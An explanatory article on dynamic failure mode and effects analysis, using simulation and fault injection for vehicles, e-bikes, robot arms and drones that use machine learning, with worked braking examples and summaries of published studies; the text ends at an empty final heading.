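# Dynamic FMEA by simulation and fault injection for vehicles and robots that use machine learning

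## What the analysis records and how a simulator fills it in

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, usually before a product exists, what would happen if each of its parts failed. Engineers list the components, the ways each one can fail, and the effects and severity of each failure. US military procedures described a version of the method in 1949, NASA's contractors were using it by the early 1960s, and car makers adopted it in the 1970s. Experienced engineers usually fill in the effects from their own knowledge of the system.

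Dynamic FMEA uses simulation for one part of the analysis, finding the effects of a failure. Engineers deliberately introduce the failure into a running model of the system (fault injection), let the model keep running, and record what happens. The method suits cars and robots that rely on machine learning, because the consequences of a wrong output from a trained network are hard to predict and dangerous to test on a real road.

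"Dynamic FMEA" has another meaning in manufacturing. *SQUADfps* (Koo, Rothbauer and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Bosch and Siemens on a "dynamic process-FMEA", a worksheet that software regenerates whenever a factory rearranges its machines for a new product. The product's owner scores how serious each production error would be, and the factory's owner scores how often each machine makes it. The software then combines the scores for the machines in use, without simulating any failures.

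### One row of the worksheet

Each row of an FMEA table covers one way in which one component can fail. *AutoSteve*, Price's account of a commercial FMEA program for car wiring, includes a row from an airbag circuit for a horn relay, which is an electrically operated switch. The failure mode is that the switch sticks open. The effects are that the horn stays silent in a crash, as expected, and that the front airbag and its warning lamp never work. The row therefore lists the possible death of the occupants as the final consequence.

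Three scores usually follow. *Combining Functional and Structural Reasoning for Safety Analysis of Electrical Designs* (Price, Pugh and colleagues, 1997) gives the common scheme, in which each score runs from 1 to 10 and 10 is the worst. Severity is how bad the consequences are, and occurrence is how often the failure will happen. Detection is whether anyone or anything can spot the failure, so a high score means it will probably go unnoticed. Engineers multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which they use to rank the rows.

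The product is a crude measure. A failure with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 2 gets 36, the same as one with severity 3, occurrence 4 and detection 3, although the first might kill someone and the second might be a nuisance. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the number with an "action priority" rating. Both methods depend on the effect entry. If the engineers get the effect wrong, the severity score is wrong too, and an airbag failure can rank far below a horn failure.

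### From wiring to trained networks

Software has filled in the effect entry since the 1990s. According to Price, a large FMEA could take engineers several months by hand, and they often did it late, after the design had settled and changes had become expensive. A group at Aberystwyth in Wales had a first prototype of a program called FLAME in 1991. Aberystwyth University's *FLAME* page describes the project that followed from 1993 to 1995, in which the partners Jaguar and Ford were to try the software in their own work. Ford then paid for a version linked to a commercial circuit-drawing tool. This became AutoSteve, and Ford adopted its second version internationally.

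FLAME simulated the working circuit through a sequence of switch operations, repeated the sequence with each failure of each component, and reported the differences. Price and colleagues estimated that analyzing a simple headlight circuit with 92 failure modes by hand would take a week of work. The program took about ten minutes, and an engineer then spent perhaps a couple of hours checking its report.

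The simulation behind this was qualitative. Each resistance in the circuit was zero, an ordinary load or infinite, and the program worked out where current flowed without calculating how much. This was deliberate because a numerical simulation needed details, such as wire lengths, that nobody had early in a design. The qualitative simulation could handle about 85% of the circuitry of a modern car. It could not handle a partly corroded switch contact, for example, because the effect, a slightly dimmer bulb, depends on how much current flows.

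Most errors of a learned component resemble the corroded contact. An object detector, the network that finds cars and people in camera images, seldom fails completely like a cut wire. More often it places a pedestrian two metres too far to the left, loses a van for half a second, or reports an obstacle where there is only a shadow. The effect depends on when the error occurs, what else is on the road, and whether later software corrects it. For instance, a tracking program may keep a record of the van until the detector finds it again. When an error disappears before it affects the vehicle's behaviour, engineers call this masking.

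An engineer working without a simulator has to keep all of this in mind at once. Predictions made this way can be wrong even for much simpler machines. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) found that simulation results differed from what the designer expected for 5 of 13 faults in an e-bike's motor control. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov, Vock and their co-authors (2026) reviewed 95 papers and judged it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven systems. They call for dynamic risk assessment and "intelligent fault injection", among other things.

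### A missed obstacle, worked through

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A car's camera and detection network can detect a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. The network processes 10 frames a second, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the network detects the obstacle. In the failure mode, the network misses the obstacle for several frames in a row, starting with the first frame in which it should have detected it.

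At speed *v* the car needs *v*²/(2 × 6) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 33.3 m, which leaves 6.7 m to spare, and every missed frame uses up 2 m. After three missed frames the car still stops, with 0.7 m left. After four it has 32 m left to brake and reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 32) = 4 m/s. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) it needs 18.75 m to stop and loses 1.5 m per frame, so it can miss 14 frames and still stop in time.

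| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Missed frames tolerated | Outcome of four missed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 31 | stops 27.7 m short |
| 15 m/s | 18.8 m | 14 | stops 15.3 m short |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 3 | hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 52.1 m | none: it hits at 12 m/s with no frame missed | hits the obstacle at 16.3 m/s |

So one failure mode has several effects. An engineer who wrote "late braking, possible collision" in the row would be right but would have no good reason to choose any particular severity score.

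The timing of the missed frames matters as much as the car's speed. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, detects the obstacle at 40 m and brakes normally, and the four missed frames come one second later. If the software has a tracker that remembers the obstacle, braking continues and the error is masked. If the software releases the brakes whenever the obstacle drops out of view, the car travels at 14 m/s without braking for 1.4 m per frame, or 5.6 m in all. Uninterrupted braking would have stopped it 6.7 m before the obstacle, so it still stops about a metre short. Four missed frames caused a collision at the start of the manoeuvre, but they do not cause one a second into it, with or without the tracker.

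This case can be calculated by hand only because the car drives straight, the obstacle stands still and the brakes never vary. If the obstacle were a cyclist, another car followed close behind and the software could swerve instead of braking, no formula would apply.

### From fault list to finished row

The simulated analysis starts with a list of faults, much of which may already exist. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) describes an earlier simulation-assisted FMEA that takes its injections from the fault catalogues engineers had drawn up for the ordinary worksheet. An entry such as "camera fails" is specific enough for engineers to discuss, but a simulator needs a fault model, which is a rule that specifies which value to corrupt, by how much, from when and for how long.

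In *Software Faults Emulation at Model-Level*, Bonfiglio, Montecchi and colleagues classify a software component's failures by the output that other components receive, which can be missing, early, late, grossly wrong or subtly wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each fault in five fields: its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. Recording the expected hazard is useful because it commits the engineers to a prediction before they see the result. For the invented car, the fields would be missing detection, first frame within 40 m, four frames, total loss of the object, and collision with the obstacle.

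The simulator next does the golden run, which plays a scenario with no fault. A scenario fixes the road, the other road users and the starting conditions. The golden run is the reference for everything that follows, and it also shows whether the healthy system can handle the scenario. At 25 m/s, the invented car cannot handle the scenario even without a fault.

The injected run repeats the same scenario from the same starting state, with one fault switched on. Bonfiglio and colleagues wrap each fault in a trigger, a condition in the code that stays false until a chosen time or input arrives, so they can build every fault into the model at once and activate them one at a time. If the simulator uses random numbers, for example to model other drivers, both runs need to use the same numbers or be repeated enough times to tell the effect of the fault from chance.

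For a vehicle, the simulation also has to be a closed loop, meaning that what the car does changes what it senses next. If the car brakes late, it gets closer to the obstacle, which then fills more of the next image and may be easier to detect. Recorded footage cannot reproduce this because the software under test has no effect on the recorded car's movement. Engineers can learn from a recording that the detector missed an object, but not whether the miss mattered.

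The engineers then compare the runs. FLAME compared lists of functions, which could show, for example, that the dipped beam should have come on but did not. A moving vehicle needs a numerical safety measure, such as the smallest gap to another object, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) or the speed at impact. Some methods also check the injected run against a requirement. *Model-Based Safety Analysis using Fault Injection* (Sieverding, Kacimi and Böde, 2014) describes a procedure in which a tool turns a formal safety requirement into an observer, a small program that detects whether the simulated system reaches a forbidden state. The procedure can produce a finished FMEA table.

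The two comparisons can give different results. With three missed frames at 20 m/s, the invented car's final gap shrinks from 6.7 m in the golden run to 0.7 m, but the car still meets the requirement not to hit anything. A worksheet that records only collisions would list the three missed frames as harmless, even though they would have caused a crash on a slightly wetter road.

Last, the engineers write the row and decide how to fit several effects into it. Snooke and Lee (2014), in *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, separate the effects by operating mode. One of their rows, for the fuel system of a light aircraft with two engines, covers a broken pipe just above the right-hand pump. In normal operation, the right engine loses its supply and the right wing tank ends up fuller than expected. When the right engine is drawing from the opposite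 wing, the left tank has too much fuel instead. Doing the same for a car would mean recording the speed and scenario beside every effect. Some teams may prefer to keep only the worst case, which shortens the table but omits the finding that the fault is harmless at 15 m/s. Keeping every effect requires more simulation, because each additional speed, start time or second fault multiplies the number of runs.

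### Which scores the runs supply

The simulation provides the effect directly, such as the car hitting the obstacle at 4 m/s, and most of the information needed to score severity. Someone still has to decide whether hitting a parked trailer at 4 m/s scores 5 or 7, and whether hitting a pedestrian at that speed scores 9. In FLAME, engineers entered severity scores once for each function of the car, with entries such as "dipped beam absent when expected", and the program looked them up. When a failure had a complicated mix of effects, the program left the score blank for a person to fill in.

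Simulation can also inform the detection score if the simulated system includes its monitors, the programs that watch for trouble while the vehicle is running. An alarm is useful only if it comes in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* therefore activates faults close to critical places, such as the edge of a restricted zone, and tests whether the monitor reacts while the vehicle can still recover. Suppose the invented car has a monitor that needs half a second of missing detections before it applies the brakes. At 15 m/s, the car stops with 13.75 m to spare. At 20 m/s, with the same delay, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. A single detection score for "monitor present" would not show this difference.

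Occurrence scores have to come from outside the simulation, because the engineers inject the faults themselves and the number of times a fault appears in the runs depends on their test plan. Price and colleagues took occurrence from component reliability figures, which their partner companies already mapped onto the 1-to-10 scale. A score of 1 might mean a 1 in 50,000 chance that a relay will get stuck closed during the life of the car. Bombarda and colleagues asked the e-bike's designer to score the frequency of each fault. In two rows of Snooke and Lee's aircraft table, the risk priority numbers are 48 and 64, which are severity times detection (6 × 8 and 8 × 8), so occurrence does not affect that ranking.

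The omission matters most when someone reads a campaign's crash rate as a risk. If 5% of injected runs end in a collision, then 5% is the probability of a collision given the fault and given that mix of scenarios. In symbols,

P(collision through the fault) = P(fault) × P(collision | fault).

The simulation estimates the second factor. For a relay, the first can come from decades of failure records. For a learned detector, the nearest equivalent is its miss rate on test images, which changes with rain, darkness and the kind of object. The two factors are therefore not independent. For example, a detector may miss obstacles mainly on wet nights, when stopping distances are also longest. A campaign that injects faults equally often on dry and wet roads would then understate the danger.

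### Where to put the fault

Engineers can corrupt a vehicle that uses machine learning at three main places along the path from the world to the steering wheel.

The earliest injection point is the sensor data. The platform in *FaultGene* (2026) is hardware-in-the-loop, meaning that the software runs on real computing hardware while a simulator supplies the world. The platform delays the time stamps on sensor data, and once a delay exceeds what the perception software can tolerate, that frame counts as lost. It also shifts the recorded position and angle of a sensor to imitate a camera or laser scanner that has been knocked out of alignment. Injecting faults at this point exercises everything downstream, including the network, so engineers can see what perception error each fault causes. This requires simulated sensor data realistic enough for the network to respond to it much as it would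 to real data.

The second place is the perception output, the list of objects that the network passes on to the planning software. Here the engineers delete the van from the list or move it, without altering the images. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, built a fault module into the simulator for their autonomous racing car. It can delay or disturb the sensors and alter the output of any module in the driving software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studies false perceptions. Corrupting the object list takes little effort, and it lets engineers try errors that they would not know how to provoke with an image. But the engineers have to assume the error. The missed-obstacle example is of this kind, and it doesn't explain why a network would miss an obstacle for exactly four frames.

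The third place is inside the network, in its weights, the millions of numbers set by training. If a memory fault flips one bit of a weight, the network uses the wrong number in every later computation until somebody reloads the memory, so the fault is persistent. A flipped bit in a processor's register, which holds values in current use, is usually transient and spoils a single computation. *FaultGene* injects register faults, using existing tools to flip chosen bits in the processor and the graphics chip and let the wrong values spread through the driving software. For both kinds of fault, engineers need the actual network and have to choose carefully which bit to flip. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into a number with 39 digits.

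Faults can also be injected further downstream. Those in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* corrupt the orders the vehicle follows, for example by skipping a checkpoint, but not its sensing or perception.

### Malfunctions and performance limits

A flipped bit is a fault in the strict sense, an abnormal condition in the machine. The wrong number it produces is an error, and if the car doesn't brake as a result, that is a failure. A detector that misses an overturned trailer because its training images contained none also makes an error, but no part of the car is broken. Separate international standards for road vehicles cover the two cases.

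ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of safety-related electrical and electronic systems (ISO 2018, second edition). The vocabulary part of the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), excludes the nominal performance of these systems, meaning how well they do their job when everything works. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, where the specification of the function falls short or the system does not perform well enough.

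Both standards apply to the invented car. If its detector loses the obstacle because of a damaged weight, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If low sun blinds the camera, it falls under ISO 21448. So does the crash at 25 m/s in the golden run, where the permitted speed is too high for the car to stop within the distance it can see. The simulator produces the same four missed frames and the same 4 m/s impact whether the cause is the weight or the sun, so one set of runs can serve both analyses. The occurrence entry for the damaged weight needs hardware failure rates, while the one for low sun needs the detector's measured performance. The remedies also differ, since error-correcting memory does not help a camera blinded by the sun.

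Neither standard makes simulated FMEA routine. Bonfiglio and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 requires safety analysis of software without specifying how to do it. The engineers who run the campaign therefore largely choose the faults, scenarios and safety measure themselves, and two teams with the same car could fill in the same row differently.

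## An e-bike controller: the engineer's predictions against the simulated effects

An FMEA table normally holds either an expert's prediction or a simulated result, so readers can't check one against the other. Bombarda and colleagues at the University of Bergamo collected both for the same faults in an e-bike's motor control.

The e-bike is a useful first case because it has no learned component. Its controller follows a short formula, and the engineer who made the predictions designed it. An engineer predicting the effects of a trained network's wrong output knows much less about the system and will probably do no better. Simple faults also avoid the argument, common with networks, over whether the network would really make the injected error.

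### The bike and its faults

The researchers modeled the bike in Simulink, a block-diagram simulation program from MathWorks. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller compares the speed the rider chooses with the measured speed, and responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Its output is the duty cycle, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the battery's voltage reaches the motor. A second sensor detects which of six sectors the rotor is in, and the switching logic uses this to choose which motor windings to power.

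Two of the researchers listed 15 faults. The speed sensor and the sector sensor can each break, pick up noise, amplify the signal, report late or stick at one value, which gives ten faults. The other five affect the controller, whose output can be zero, noisy, amplified, inverted or constant. The bike's designer scored every fault from 1 to 5 for plausibility, frequency and criticality, and the researchers kept any fault that scored at least 3 on one of these. This removed only the two sensor amplification errors, which had scored 1 on all three scales. It kept the inverted output, which the designer thought critical but very unlikely.

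The researchers then modelled the remaining 13 faults in Simulink Fault Analyzer, an add-on that attaches a fault to a chosen signal. Each fault has a behaviour, such as adding noise or holding the signal constant, and a trigger, which can be a set time, a mouse click or a condition such as "motor speed above 50 rpm". The designer accepted seven of the fault models without changes and asked for small corrections to the other six. In a structured interview, the designer predicted the effect of each fault. The researchers ran the simulations and compared the results with these predictions.

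### Five disagreements

The simulation bore out the designer's prediction for eight faults. These are the other five:

| Injected fault | Designer's prediction | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sector sensor stuck at one value | Very high currents; the motor slows, stops and stays still | Very high currents, but the speed oscillates around zero or falls slowly; harsh acceleration once the fault ends |
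| Noisy sector sensor | Extremely high currents; the motor stops | The simulation halts with an error |
| Noisy controller output | Large oscillations in the currents | Slight, constant oscillations |
| Amplified controller output | The controller saturates and the bike accelerates needlessly | Marked oscillations, then normal behaviour |
| Constant controller output | The motor accelerates until it reaches electrical equilibrium or the fault ends | Full power, then none when the fault ends, so the speed swings between very high and very low |

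With the constant output, the bike reached about 40 km/h, above the 25 km/h that most European countries allow. The designer had foreseen the acceleration and given the fault the top criticality score, but had not predicted that the bike would also slow at about 2 m/s² without the rider braking. That is a third of the braking in the invented car example, but it could throw a cyclist off balance.

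The swing depends on how the researchers modelled the fault. By default, a conditional trigger removes the fault as soon as its condition becomes false, and a separate setting keeps the fault on until the end of the run. The researchers at first overlooked this setting when they modelled a broken speed sensor. If the controller output stuck permanently, the bike would presumably reach 40 km/h without the repeated braking, which is close to what the designer predicted.

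The designer expected that amplifying the output would make the controller hit its maximum and accelerate the bike, but in the simulation the speed control oscillated and then recovered. Feedback probably explains this milder result. The amplified output makes the bike too fast, so the measured speed rises above the requested speed and the controller cuts its output. A constant output prevents this kind of recovery because the controller's calculations no longer reach the motor.

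The simulation of the noisy sector sensor produced no result about the motor. The noise turned the sector number into 0, but the model of the inverter (the circuit that feeds the motor's windings) accepts only 1 to 6, so the simulation stopped. Bombarda and colleagues trace this to a bug in the inverter model and say that the system should ideally make an emergency stop and slow down gradually. The designer's prediction of extreme currents may well be right. Finding the bug was useful because the designer had not considered that the inverter could receive an invalid value, but it does not show an unexpected effect on the bike.

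### How much the comparison supports

Excluding the noisy sector sensor, the simulated effects partly differed from the designer's predictions for 4 faults out of 12. The noisy and amplified outputs had milder effects than predicted, while the stuck sector sensor and the constant output had unpleasant effects that the designer had not mentioned. The study reports no second round of scoring, so it is unclear whether these differences would have changed any row's criticality.

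The sample is also small. If the 13 faults had been chosen at random, 5 mismatches would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of about 18% to 64%, but two of the researchers chose them. The only expert was a co-author who had designed the controller, approved the fault models and worked on the bike model, so the comparison measures how well one engineer could predict the behaviour of a familiar simulation. Because a simulator has errors of its own, the comparison does not show whether the engineer or the simulation was right about a physical e-bike.

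Still, in the four remaining mismatches, the designer mostly described whether the bike would end up stopped or accelerating. The simulation also showed what happened along the way, including oscillations, their size, and the controller's reaction when the fault ended. These details are hard to work out in one's head, even for a controller with a known formula. Whether a car crashes after losing sight of an obstacle for a few frames depends on the sequence of events, so experts are likely to be worst at predicting the effects that matter most.

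### The work around the simulation

Building the original bike model took only about 100 hours, but Bombarda and colleagues estimate that they spent six months learning enough about the motor, the battery and the rest of the bike to design realistic faults.

The Bergamo researchers had to change their design to simulate electromagnetic interference, which would disturb every cable in the same area of the circuit board. The tool could not apply one noise fault to several signals, so they created a block that outputs zero, put the noise on that block, and added its output to each affected signal. By contrast, *Simulation-Driven Safety Analysis Through Fault Injection Testing*, a MathWorks talk (Håbring, 2024), presents fault injection as needing no change to the original design.

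The tool also could not activate two faults on one signal, such as a speed sensor that is noisy and then breaks. The researchers could either put one fault at each end of the connection, which handles only two faults, or write a new behaviour that combines them. The 13 faults form 78 pairs, and in 22 of them both faults affect the same signal. Some of the 22 make no physical sense, such as an output that is both zero and inverted. For the rest, someone has to define the combined effect before the simulator can run it.

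Part of the benefit came from specifying the faults, which led the designer to think of others, including battery degradation and inverter faults, that had never been considered in the design work. The designer also proposed a backup speed sensor that takes over when the noise on the main one passes a threshold. With this backup, the simulated bike followed the requested speed despite the fault.

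### The helicopter study

The method behind Simulink Fault Analyzer comes from earlier work on an unmanned ultralight helicopter, which Rhein, Bimbi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Simulation-Driven Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of Flight Control System Architectures*. They made the comparison stricter by formalizing the worksheet's effects so that software could check them against simulations. MathWorks' *Perform a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis on a Rotorcraft UAV* explains how this works for the helicopter's 133 failure modes. Engineers link each predicted effect to a small function that examines the simulation's output. For each row, the software injects only that row's fault, runs the linked flight scenarios, and flags the row with a warning if the prediction and the result disagree.

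This removes most of the judgement the Bergamo group needed when a prediction was half right. It also limits what the comparison can find, because each function checks only for the effect an engineer has already described. If someone had checked the e-bike in this way for "accelerates to full power", the constant output would have passed and the sudden braking would have gone unnoticed. The helicopter example gives no mismatch rate to compare with the e-bike's, because MathWorks demonstrates the check on two rows, both of which pass, and gives no total for the table.

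### An expert team and a fuel-injection model

A team of experts had a similar record in an earlier comparison on car electronics. *Towards an automatic approach for hardware verification according to ISO 26262* (Sini, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2018) examines a circuit that monitors the power drawn by a self-driving car's video interface. The experts inspected the design and classified each component failure as safe or dangerous. A program then simulated the failures one at a time and classified a failure as safe if the output stayed within 5% of the golden run and one amplifier's current no more than doubled. The program agreed with the experts on 11 of 18 failure modes (61%), rated five more severely and rated two less severely.

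Most of this disagreement was about what an error meant rather than how large it was. In three of the five cases where the program was more severe, the experts called the failure safe because the circuit would read too high. They consistently treated a reading that was too low as dangerous, presumably because a low reading can hide an overload while a high one only causes a false alarm. The program's 5% rule ignored the direction of the error. The two cases where the program was more lenient are more worrying. According to Sini and colleagues, the simulation in one never reached the conditions in which the circuit reads too low, and in the other it could not show that the circuit had stopped working properly.

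The experts and the program disagreed on 5 of the 15 resistor rows, but a total would have hidden this because the differences happened to cancel. When the failure modes of the five resistors are weighted by how often each occurs, both put 75% of resistor failures in the dangerous class.

*Automatic Failure Mode and Effect Analysis of Electronic Fuel Injection Model* (Lee, Lee and Na, 2022) compares a conventional worksheet row with simulations of a drifting throttle sensor. The conventional row listed one effect, engine hesitation, with a severity of 6. In the simulations, a lasting 10% error only reduced fuel economy (severity 4), a transient 40% error caused hesitation (6), and a lasting 60% error stopped the engine (8). The conventional row covered only the middle case. Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores ranked the three effects in the wrong order, with 16 for poor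 fuel economy, 12 for hesitation and 8 for a stopped engine, because the fuel-economy row had the highest occurrence and detection scores.

The conventional row agreed less well with the wider campaign. Of 40 drift faults that Lee and colleagues injected into the throttle sensor, 30 were masked, 6 stopped the engine and only 4 caused hesitation. This is weaker evidence about experts than the e-bike study, because the researchers who built the tool also wrote the conventional table, and a careful committee might have listed all three effects. The simulated severities also depend on human-written rules, such as a score of 8 whenever the engine speed reaches zero.

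### When the rest of the system compensates

Feedback can also make an analysis of a single part too pessimistic. *Multilevel Simulation Methodology for FMECA Study Applied to a Complex Cyber-Physical System* (2020) injected 32 short circuits and breaks into the power supply of an industrial motor drive (FMECA is FMEA with a ranking by criticality). Judged by the power supply alone, 10 faults were critical. When the simulation included the motor and its control software, only 6 were, because the control system compensated for the other four. This comparison involves two simulations and no expert, but an engineer who assesses one circuit at a time could make the same overestimate. The measurements cover only steady running, so the four faults may not be harmless while the motor starts up.

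Sini, D'Auria and Violante (2020), in *Towards Vehicle-Level Simulator Aided Failure Mode, Effect, and Diagnostic Analysis*, consider expert classification effective for parts with a clear chain from cause to effect, such as the mechanism that stops a car window from trapping a hand, but unreliable when a fault's effect depends on how the whole vehicle moves. Their example is a car with a separate motor for each rear wheel, in which a failed power switch weakens the left motor and makes the car pull to one side. They added software that limits the healthy motor to the speed of the damaged one. During straight acceleration to 130 km/h, this reduced both the car's sideways drift and its heading error. Through a series of curves at 100 km/h, it still reduced the drift but increased the heading error, because it held back a wheel that needed to turn at a different speed.

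## Robots: faults injected into simulated arms, mobile robots and drones

Engineers can judge most faults in a car by how close it comes to other objects, because it should not touch any of them. A robot arm has to touch things to do its work, sometimes with a person standing beside it. A wrong movement may be harmless in free air but break a part or crush a hand that is in the way.

### From a robot model to faulty controllers

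Juez Uriagereka, Amparan and colleagues (2019), in *Design-Time Safety Assessment of Robotic Systems Using Fault Injection Simulation*, injected faults into an impedance controller, which regulates how an arm yields to contact. The controller makes the arm's hand behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its target position. In simplified form, the force it applies is

F = K × (target position − measured position) − D × speed,

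where K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damping. The controller converts this force into a torque for each joint motor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 500 N/m and the arm is resting at its target when the position reading jumps by 10 cm. The spring force becomes 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg load. If nothing is in the way, the arm moves 10 cm and settles there. If a worker's hand blocks it at the start, the arm presses on the hand with 50 N until someone corrects the reading. An engineer can't tell which of these effects the fault will have without knowing what is next to the arm.

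The researchers used tools from RobMoSys, a European project on assembling robot software from reusable models. The Spanish research centre Tecnalia, the French research agency CEA and the company AKEO Plus built the project's safety tools, called eITUS. An engineer draws the controller as components with input and output ports in Papyrus for Robotics, a modelling program. A safety engineer then uses the program's FMEA view to list how each component can fail. In RobMoSys' *eITUS Safety View for Papyrus4Robotics*, the safety engineer also links failure modes to written requirements, such as a limit of 0.25 m/s on the arm's speed.

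The safety engineer then writes a fault list, with a fault model for each failure to try. A script reads the list and inserts a saboteur into the model, a small block that corrupts the signal passing through a port. The tool generates new controller code from the altered model and runs it on a virtual arm in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The engineers compare the recorded signals with those of the golden run. Because the worksheet and the controller belong to one model, the engineers can trace a dangerous run back to its failure mode and requirement.

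This mainly yields the longest time a fault can last before the arm moves unsafely. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues wanted such figures to refine the safety requirements and choose countermeasures. For the speed limit, the refined requirement would be that the software must detect the fault and react before the arm exceeds 0.25 m/s. RobMoSys gives no such time for the arm, so its demonstration is evidence that the workflow runs, but not of how dangerous the faults were.

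RobMoSys also overstates the method by presenting it as a way to explore all possible behaviours. The simulator tries only the faults on the list, and it cannot try every possible start time and duration for each one. According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Papyrus, the tool first generated faulty code only for OROCOS, a framework for robot control, and left the more widely used ROS 2 to a future revision.

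### How long a fault may last

Tecnalia's researchers had already used their *Sabotage* framework (2018) to measure tolerable fault times for an automated car. *Sabotage* inserts the same kind of saboteur and accepts either a virtual vehicle or a virtual robot. Engineers inject one fault at one place, change its duration from run to run, and find the duration at which the vehicle first breaks a safety limit.

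Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, simulated a small urban car taking a curve at up to 45 km/h. Under ISO 26262, controllability means the driver's ability to avoid harm. The researchers applied the term to the car's own reactions, because nobody would be steering. They set two limits. The steering must not reach its maximum, and the car must stay within its lane, which allows a sideways error of

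(lane width − car width) / 2 = (2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 m.

They found that the car could lose its satellite position for 177 ms and remain controllable. At 45 km/h it travels 2.2 m in that time.

The companion study *Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two time intervals. The fault tolerant time interval runs from the fault to the hazard. The car must detect the fault and react within a shorter part of that interval, because it also needs time to recover.

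| Function | Injected fault | Time to detect and react | Time from fault to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | stuck at its maximum or minimum | 70 ms | 196 ms |
| Planner | stuck at a random value | 155 ms | 327 ms |
| Trajectory controller | stuck outside its normal range | 240 ms | 400 ms |

Juez and colleagues concluded from these times that the steering needs a backup, because it has to be working again within 70 ms. They also used the golden run to set a requirement that, in an urban curve below 45 km/h, the car may not turn more than 15% faster than it does without a fault. For the planner, they considered it enough to reduce the car's functions and return control to the driver. But no driver can take over in 155 ms, so the software would have to steer safely in the meantime. They left the acceptable handover time to future work.

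The times also depend on the chosen limit. The companion study allows a sideways error of 0.8 m, half the difference between a 3.5 m lane and a 1.9 m car width. Its car, a Renault Twizy, is only about 1.2 m wide and would have more room. Both studies cover a single driving situation, and a faster car or a tighter curve would presumably leave less time.

How often a fault recurs also matters. In *Model-based Fault Injection Experiments for the Safety Analysis of Exoskeleton System*, Fabarisov, Mamaev and colleagues (2021) simulated a motorized leg support for elderly people. While it walked, they froze the angle reading of the right knee and set the speed reading to zero, for between 0.05 and 3 seconds. They counted a failure when a joint left its permitted range, such as the knee bending the wrong way, because this could injure the wearer. The controller coped with isolated faults of up to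 0.3 seconds, but when faults came in quick succession it overcompensated, and the limit fell to 0.1 seconds. If the worksheet listed only the tolerable duration for an isolated fault, that limit would be too long for a loose connector that keeps cutting out.

Engineers can sweep the size of a fault in the same way. MathWorks' *Conduct Fault Sensitivity Study on Warehouse Robot* describes a wheeled robot with an emergency brake that should engage when the robot spins uncontrollably. The fault multiplies the robot's turning command, and 16 runs raise the multiplier from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.2. The brake first engages at 2.6. In the linked FMEA sheet, the row for this fault fails its check at 2 and passes once the engineer changes the multiplier to 2.6. That change doesn't make the robot safer, because it only makes the fault large enough to trigger the brake. The example doesn't examine the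 effect of smaller, undetected spins, which the row should still include.

### Drones

The shortest faults spoil a single computation. In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) flipped one bit in one instruction per flight on the computer guiding a simulated drone. The computer maps the obstacles, plans a path and calculates flight commands, and the researchers divided the flips equally among these three stages. In each of four environments they flew 100 golden (fault-free) flights, 300 flights with a flip, and another 600 to test two error detectors. At about five minutes each, the 1,000 flights for one environment take 83 hours in sequence. Hsiao and colleagues say this time limited the size of their campaign.

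| Environment | No fault | One bit flip | One bit flip, with the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The percentages are the share of flights that reached their destination. The largest drop was 9.7 points, among dense obstacles, but with this many flights the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points. The success rates also don't measure delays. Among dense obstacles, the slowest successful flight with a flip took 93% longer than normal, which matters for a drone with a small battery.

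Bit flips in the obstacle map did little harm, because when one cell of an obstacle became free space, the cells around it still marked the obstacle. Flips in planning and control could send the drone the wrong way. This ranking may not hold for a drone with learned perception, because a network that overlooks an obstacle for several frames leaves no neighbouring cells to mark it. In *MAVFI*, the mapping, planning and control programs are conventional, and the only learned component is the better of the two error detectors, a small network trained on error-free flights. When the drone's internal values stop resembling those flights, the computer recalculates its command.

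Drones can also lose a sensor altogether. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool that injects failures of the gyroscope, accelerometer, GPS, compass or barometer into a drone's control software. The tool stores each test as a set of faults with their start times, so it can test several failures in one flight and avoid repeating a combination.

### People within reach

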